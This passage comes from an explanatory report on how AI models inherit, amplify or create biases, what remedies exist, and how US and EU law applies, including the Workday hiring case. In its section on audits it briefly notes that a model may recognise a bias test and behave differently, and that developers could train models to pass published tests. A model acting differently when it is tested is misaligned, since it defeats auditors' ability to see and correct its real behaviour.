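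GPT-4o-mini classified the sentiment of the reviews and summaries, so some of the apparent changes may be classification errors. Alessa and colleagues did not compare the models' summaries with summaries by people, who might also flatten the tone of a review. The experiment therefore shows that changes in tone affect people's stated choices, but it does not show whether the models' tendency to change tone is inherited, amplified or new.

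### From users to training text

A bias can reach a later model only if it enters text or decisions that a developer collects. One way this can happen is by changing users' opinions. The abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that a biased writing assistant changed users' attitudes more than similar suggestions presented as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the effect.

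A model's habits can also enter people's writing directly, without changing anyone's mind. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites research in which LLMs polished Reddit posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity and revealed less about their writers' politics, personality, gender and age. Sourati and colleagues argue that such text then shapes how people write and what future models learn. Their article is an opinion piece, and its evidence for this is mostly about style. It does not trace a particular prejudice from a model into its users' writing and then into another model's training data.

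### Repeated learning from model output

An invented example illustrates the last link. Suppose 55% of surgeons in people's stories are men and 45% are women. A model learns these frequencies exactly but writes at a temperature of 0.8, which slightly favours the more common option. This temperature raises the odds of a man to the power of 1/0.8 = 1.25, from 55/45 = 1.22 to 1.22^1.25 = 1.29, so 56.2% of the model's surgeons are men. A second model learns from the first model's stories, a third from the second's, and so on. The table shows the share of male surgeons in the stories of several of these models. In the last column, half of the training stories for each model after the first are new ones by people, who still make 55% of surgeons men.

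| Model | Learns only from the previous model | Learns half from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| 2nd | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| 3rd | 59.7% | 57.5% |
| 5th | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| 10th | 86.6% | 58.2% |

A slight lean becomes a strong one unless new text from people is added, in which case the share levels off just above 58%. If people begin to write like the model, though, their stories will do less to limit the next model's lean. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 55%, apart from chance variation, so learning from a model's output enlarges a lean only if something also favours the more common answer at each step.

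Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested a related process by passing text along chains of models. They started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts. The first model in a chain rephrased the text, continued it or wrote a new text inspired by it. The researchers then gave the result to another copy of the same model with the same instruction, and so on. They ran five 50-step chains for every combination of text, task and model, using six models.

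The study measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten the texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The texts changed more when the task left more freedom, so continuing a text changed it more than rephrasing it did.

Perez and colleagues describe this drift with a straight line:

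value after 50 steps = a + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another brings the value closer to a resting point, a / (1 − s). For example, if a is 0.1 and s is 0.5, a text that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.5, then 0.35, while one that starts at 0 goes to 0.1, then 0.15. Both approach 0.2. Every combination of model, task and property had such a resting point. Repetition can therefore reduce a tendency or increase it, depending on which side of the resting point the text starts.

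Results from the first step often predicted later results poorly. In one task, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Testing only a single answer could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong model for a task with many steps.

The researchers did not retrain the models in these chains, so the results show what happens when models repeatedly rewrite text, not when they repeatedly learn from it. Perez and colleagues cite other experiments in which each model trained on the previous one's output. Those models sometimes came to produce only the most likely outputs.

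There is less evidence from models in everyday use. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 picked up its susceptibility to misleading hints from earlier tuned models, but they did not test this.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

If people were absorbing models' biases, their errors should have become more like the models' errors after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tests this with yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the same questions as the website's users. For each subject, such as economics or health, the study calculates how far the average forecast was above or below the actual outcomes.

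The correlation of 0.87 mentioned earlier is between this pattern in the models and the pattern in people before ChatGPT, who could not have learned their errors from it. For people after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what a feedback loop would produce.

But both correlations are calculated from only five subjects. The first narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), the second is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.65), and the change between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). Much of the change comes from technology, which had only eight questions in the later period. Without that subject, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after. The result is no evidence that people absorbed the models' biases, nor does it show that people became more independent of the models or learned to correct for the models' errors.

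A separate test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The users' combined forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for that, the study estimates that they moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a margin of error from 3% away from them to 7% towards them. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 2%.

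The timing made any influence even harder to find. The later forecasts date from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and before the three models in the study existed. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to trust a model's answers. Wilson and colleagues' participants were in a very different position, with four minutes to compare five strangers.

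### The loop as a whole

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, come closest to observing the loop in real use. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. After the release of some new GPT versions, variety fell suddenly and stayed lower, as the researchers would expect if the models were repeating users' ideas back to them. In some other cases, variety increased over time.

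This evidence is indirect. A new version can attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, which would also change their messages. Less variety doesn't necessarily mean bias, since people can converge on a correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues also analyse the loop mathematically. In their model, an AI learns from its users' beliefs, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence. A user's own opinion therefore comes back looking like confirmation, and the user counts it twice. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

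(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so even modest trust meets the condition. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group reaches the truth. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the weight given to each person usually falls as a group grows. The calculation also leaves out fact-checking and anything else an AI learns independently of its users.

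Experiments have shown that trained systems can amplify human biases and that people adopt biases from AI advice, text and images. Models trained on other models' output can also lose variety. It is least certain whether users' changed judgements reach a later model's training data and alter its biases. No study described here has traced one bias from a model to people and into a later model, so the loop can't yet support Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claim that bias grows with each generation of models. A direct test would give one group of writers a biased assistant and another group an unbiased one, train a new model on each group's writing, and compare the two models' biases.

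## How the remedy depends on the kind of bias

Some remedies target the source of a bias, so the developer has to know what that source is. Others keep an irrelevant feature from affecting the decision. These work on inherited, amplified and new biases, but only if someone has identified the feature. The table compares nine remedies.

| Remedy | Biases it can reduce | Biases it leaves |
|---|---|---|
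| Cleaner or balanced training data | Stereotypes learned from text | Stereotypes formed during use |
| Changed post-training | Biases added by ratings or rewards, such as a pull towards "no" | Stereotypes formed during use |
| Instructions in the prompt | Biases the model can correct once told | Many errors in judging probabilities |
| Editing the model's internal activity | Known biases with a recognisable internal pattern | Biases nobody has looked for |
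| Hiding identities | Reactions to names and institutions | Reactions to writing style |
| Showing options in both orders | Position bias | Preference for longer answers |
| Changing the stated goal | Habits that the old goal tolerated | Biases about groups the new goal omits |
| Using several models | Biases that differ between models | AI–AI bias, which most models share |
| Human review | Biases the reviewers lack | Biases the reviewers share |

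### Changing the training

Balancing the training text is a suitable remedy for stereotypes that a model learned from it, but the balance has to be nearly exact. Suppose 70% of the surgeons in the text are men. A model that learns this frequency and writes at a temperature of 0.5 makes 84% of its surgeons men. If the developer rebalances the text so that 55% of the surgeons are men, the model's share falls to 60%. But a model that always gives the more likely answer would still make every surgeon a man.

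Training text can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within subgroups. If half of all surgeons in the text are women but 70% of the senior ones are men, the model will still tend to write about a man when asked for a story about a senior surgeon.

Balancing the training data cannot remove a stereotype that forms during use, as in the hiring game. Removing prejudiced text would still leave the research papers that describe prejudice, and Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments suggest that a model can copy a bias from such papers.

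If a bias arises in post-training, the developer can leave the pretraining text alone. For example, the preference for harmless tasks in Nguyen's coin-toss experiment seems to have come from the pairs of chat answers, so those are the obvious thing to change.

Post-training can also overcorrect a bias, or stop it from showing in answers to direct questions while it still affects the model's decisions. Developers who change post-training need to retest both the answers and the decisions.

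### Instructions in the prompt

Adding an instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort, but the effect depends on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of biases. Prompts designed to reduce bias improved the score for position bias in opinion questions by 40.5% and accuracy on questions about social groups by 5.9%. They made almost no difference when the models compared pairs of texts, and they reduced accuracy by 4.4% on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk cost.

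These figures compare a prompt that discouraged the bias with one that encouraged it. They probably overstate how much a warning would improve on an ordinary prompt. The score for position bias is also generous. If a model picks the first option in a share p of cases, it scores

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

so a model that picks the first option half the time gets a perfect 1. Several questions had more than two options, and random choice would have picked the first only 36.8% of the time.

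The families may differ because the instruction "ignore the order" specifies exactly what a model should disregard, while a warning about mental shortcuts does not supply the right probability.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) also found that warnings did little against anchoring. Lou and Sun gave three older GPT models 62 questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for Sunday's temperature in Ottawa and gave the previous Sunday's, 68°F, along with another player's forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. The models' answers moved towards whichever forecast they saw. Telling the models to ignore the hint, reason step by step or reflect on their answer did not solve the problem. Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from several angles, such as a low forecast alongside a high one, so that no single number dominates. However, another player's forecast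 may contain real information, so some of the movement may have been reasonable.

Since such instructions had opposite effects on different models in lending, an organisation has to test them on its own model and task.

### Editing the model's internal activity

A model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Huang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged a mental shortcut or warned against it. The average difference between the resulting states gives a direction associated with the bias. The researchers then shifted the model's state away from that direction while it answered, a technique called activation steering.

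Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, so a model that had given 40 biased answers in 100 would still give about 27 to 30. Llama's performance on 25 other tests hardly changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted judgement biases.

A developer can steer a finished model without knowing which stage of training produced the bias. But the steering directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01, so each model needs its own directions. Steering also requires access to the model's internal states, which a bank or employer that rents a closed model usually lacks.

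### Changing what the model sees

Hiding authors' names and universities removes the cue behind prestige bias, whether or not a model inherited that bias. The writing style remains, so a reviewer model that prefers text written by models will still favor it. Style can also reveal a person's group, as the dialect experiments showed.

Other details can indicate the hidden trait. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, is suing Workday, whose software screens job applicants. His résumé lists Morehouse College, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue this could have indicated his race. A plaintiff in the same case alleges that gaps in employment can reveal an illness, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. An employer could also hide colleges and dates, but it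 would lose information it may have good reason to use.

Bias about writing style needs a different remedy. In the bank example, the bank could have the same model reword every letter, so that no applicant had an advantage from rewording. It would then approve about 74% of applicants, the model's rate for reworded letters, so it might have to raise its standard. It would also need to check that the rewording had not changed any facts.

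Showing a model the same two options in both orders reveals position bias, and nobody has to decide which option is better. Huang and colleagues found that the order determined the choice in 30% of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, 56% of Llama's and 66% of Qwen's. Using Qwen as a judge in this way would therefore give no consistent verdict for two thirds of the pairs. The check would not detect a bias towards long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

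### Goals, panels and people

Changing the goal can reduce biases that no one put into the training data. In the hiring game, the bonus for variety made most models hire more evenly than random choice would. Such a bonus rewards variety only across the groups it counts, so one based on race would not reduce stereotypes about age.

Using several models helps when their biases differ. Suppose three LLM judges each add 9 points to text they wrote themselves. If all three score every entry and the user averages the scores, text by any of the three models gains 3 points, so none of them has an advantage over the others. A person's text gains nothing, which leaves it at a 3-point disadvantage. If all three judges also favour model-written text in general, averaging doesn't reduce that preference.

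Human reviewers, by contrast, are better at correcting new biases than inherited ones. Most people in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment did not share the models' preference for GPT-4's advertisements, so people could in principle correct it. An inherited bias will look normal to reviewers because they share it. In the bank example, loan officers who redecided every case by their own standards would eliminate the model's 8-point preference for reworded letters, but would only reduce its 12-point gap between groups A and B to 5 points, the gap in their own decisions.

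Even that is optimistic, because a reviewer sees one file at a time. The model rejects 420 of the 1,000 group B files, and the officers would reject 350. If the officers' rejections are all among the model's, the officers would have approved one in six of the files the model rejects, but a reviewer can't tell which ones from the file. People also tend to adopt a model's bias when they see its advice. Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer should help, but in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people's first answers also became more biased after repeated exposure.

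### What audits miss

An audit finds only the biases it tests for. The three models in Huang and colleagues' study gave the unbiased answer to 83% to 91% of ambiguous questions about social groups, but picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time. An auditor who tested only for stereotypes would have rated them well. A test for racial and gender bias would also miss a preference for model-written text.

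The adverse impact ratio, the most common measure in hiring audits, is also imprecise. It divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in the study of applications for teaching jobs, the ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Suppose a model selects 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 58 of 100 from group B. The ratio is 58/70 = 0.83, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.02, so the result is consistent with both a severe disparity and no disparity. The ratio also compares different people, whose qualifications may differ. A paired test avoids that problem, but only for the features the auditor thinks to change.

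Audits can also miss a bias because the model recognises the test, or because the bias develops only over many decisions.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Whether the law requires a remedy for a bias depends more on whom it harms than on where it came from. United States law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

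The Supreme Court established the disparate impact rule for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements illegal anyway.

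Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other laws cover age and disability. A Title VII claim of disparate impact has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

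A new bias may break neither rule. People who write their own résumés are not a protected group, and neither are people whose résumés come second in a pile. In the hiring game, a model could form a stereotype about applicants from a particular town or with a particular hobby, and those applicants might have no claim under these laws.

They could have one if the unprotected group overlaps with a protected one. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants use a model to write their résumés, and a screening model accepts 74% of model-written résumés and 66% of the rest. It will then accept

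- 0.6 × 74% + 0.4 × 66% = 70.8% of the men
- 0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 66% = 68.4% of the women

An 8-point bias about writing style produces a 2.4-point gap between men and women. A court might consider that gap too small to matter. Otherwise, the employer would have to explain why a résumé's style was relevant to the job, and the women could propose rewording all the résumés as an alternative.

Title VII has no exemption for reversed biases. It protects every individual, so an employer that rates White men lower because of their race or sex is also discriminating.

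### Federal policy in the United States

Disparate impact matters for AI because usually nobody intends a model to be biased. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives this test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

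The Trump administration has moved to end disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, rules and enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*.

They mainly argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. New Haven, for example, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after White candidates did best, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the law should reach only practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An employer could probably meet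 that standard with any screening model whose scores had some connection to job performance, even if the model was biased.

The Justice Department's opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Applicants can still sue, but with less help from the federal government.

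Lending rules have changed more. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it, effective July 21, 2026. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit against the change on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

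Under the new rule, a lender still risks a claim of disparate treatment if its model charges more when an applicant's file says they are Black. A lender whose model relies on a seemingly neutral detail, such as the wording of a letter, is much safer from a claim under this Act, even if the model produces a racial gap. Mortgage lenders have less protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

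### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley's lawsuit is testing how these rules apply to a company that supplies hiring software. He sued in 2023, after applying for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and being rejected every time. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the claim of disparate impact proceed.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which would reproduce past biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs' claim does not depend on that allegation, because a tool with an entirely new bias against older applicants could have the same unequal effect.

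Workday says it only supplies software and its customers decide whom to reject. In July 2024 the court let the plaintiffs argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law, which can hold an agent directly liable for its own discrimination, as lawyers at Duane Morris explain.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says applicants reported the same rejections or silence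 whether or not the employer had switched the features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. It will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The missing ages illustrate an obstacle to any discrimination claim, since nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them.

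### State and European rules

States have kept or extended liability for unequal effects. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block, arguing that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

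New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity. They do not cover age, the issue for the largest group in the Workday case, or biases involving writing and order.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. It requires their providers to check the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. For systems that continue to learn in use, providers must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls for human overseers who understand the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November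 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

The duties on feedback and oversight cover more than inherited prejudice. But the duty to check data would cover a preference for model-written text only if that preference risked causing one of the listed harms, and checking data may not reveal a bias that comes from a reward.

### A registry, a tax and shared liability

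Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose rules against bias whether or not it harms a protected group. They want a public registry in which independent auditors record how each model performs on a shared set of tests. The tests would measure decisions as well as stated opinions and cover neglected biases, such as judging character from the shape of a face. Repeating the tests on each new model would show whether bias was growing.

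They borrow four ways of enforcing this from other industries:

- As with the energy efficiency of refrigerators, minimum standards would tighten over time, so that new models could not be more biased than the current standard allows.
- As with drugs that have side effects, regulators could keep a highly biased model out of high-stakes uses.
- As with cars that burn too much fuel, developers would pay a tax that rose with a model's bias and its sales or use.
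- As with mouldy drywall, for which the manufacturer and the builder share responsibility, developers and users would share liability, and developers would owe more if they had failed to disclose a bias.

A registry would help with the most basic problem, that nobody can correct a bias they have not found. However, developers could train their models to pass published tests. Changing the tests regularly or keeping some secret would make this harder, but would also make it harder to compare models over time or check the results independently.

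The tax and the standards both require a single figure for bias, which doesn't exist. A model's racial bias on a single task can change direction with the prompt, as Command R's did when it set mortgage rates. A regulator would also have to decide how many points of position bias are as bad as one point of racial bias. Measuring only gaps between groups could also reward bad models, since a model that approved loans at random would treat all groups alike and owe no tax.

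A ban on biased models could also do harm if it ignored how biased people are at the same task. Suppose loan officers favour group A by 5 percentage points and a model favours it by 3. Banning the model would return the decisions to the loan officers, whose bias is larger. A standard that compared the model's bias with the human one would avoid this, but it couldn't be applied to tasks that people have never done.

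Shared liability does not require an overall score, and it would give developers a reason to disclose what they know. It is harder to apply to stereotypes that form during use, because these depend on the employer's instructions, the feedback the employer gives and how long the employer runs the model. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot monitor any of these. The dispute between Workday and people who applied for jobs with its customers is partly about how to divide responsibility between the developer and the employer.

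Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn against over-regulation, doubt that any simple method will eliminate bias, and concede that their proposals may prove "laughably inadequate". They ask developers to keep old models available, disclose their data sources and give auditors checkpoints from successive stages of training. Researchers could then trace a commercial model's biases to pretraining or post-training, as they already can with OLMo, and developers would know which stage to change.
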